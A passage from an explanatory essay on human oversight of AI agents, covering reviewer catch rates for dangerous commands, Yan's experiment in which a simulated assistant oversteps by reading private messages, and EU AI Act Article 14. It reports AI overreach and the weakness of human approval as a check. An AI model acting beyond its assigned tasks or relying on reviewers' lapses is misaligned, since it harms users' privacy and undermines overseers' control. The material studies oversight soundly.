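The data also give a rough estimate of how much a human reviewer adds after the automated check. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected 6 of them, or about 5%. If auto mode and the testers had missed commands independently, the testers would have rejected about 16. People seem to miss much the same commands as auto mode, and they would probably check even less carefully if they knew a machine had already approved the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

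An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides estimates of both rates. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. So r was about 0.60 and s about 0.06, which gives a break-even error rate of 9%.

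The simulated assistant overstepped on 39% of its actions, so approval helped a great deal. If an assistant overstepped on only 1%, the same people would block about 60 excessive actions and about 580 necessary ones in every 10,000 actions. Approval would then be worthwhile only if an excessive action did about ten times as much harm as blocking a necessary one. The true r may be somewhat higher, because some participants may have welcomed actions that Yan counted as excessive, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 approved.

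Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because each prompt described the action in plain language and more than a third of the prompts were for excessive actions. Letting people write rules in advance did not help. Another 35 participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer overall than the participants who reviewed every action individually.

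In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming ability was associated with fixing silent defects, but experience with AI agents was not. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and reports that, in sessions that ran into trouble, novices at the task reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, an AI model rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the finding that experts recover better partly follows from how expertise was defined.

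### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of many AI systems whatever these rates turn out to be. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
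- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other features, the article generally forbids acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The Act leaves most cars and aircraft to separate safety laws.

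The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Critics object that such rules assume overseers can do what the law requires. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argued in 2021 that people are often unable to perform this role, and that requiring it can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

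The criticism is partly unfair to the Act, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an overseer can be competent in the job without having a high *r* and a low *s*, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure either. The Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, which gives an estimate of *a* under test conditions. The 2021 paper proposed that public bodies be required to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. A provider could gather some of that evidence before the new dates by planting errors among correct outputs and recording how overseers respond to both.
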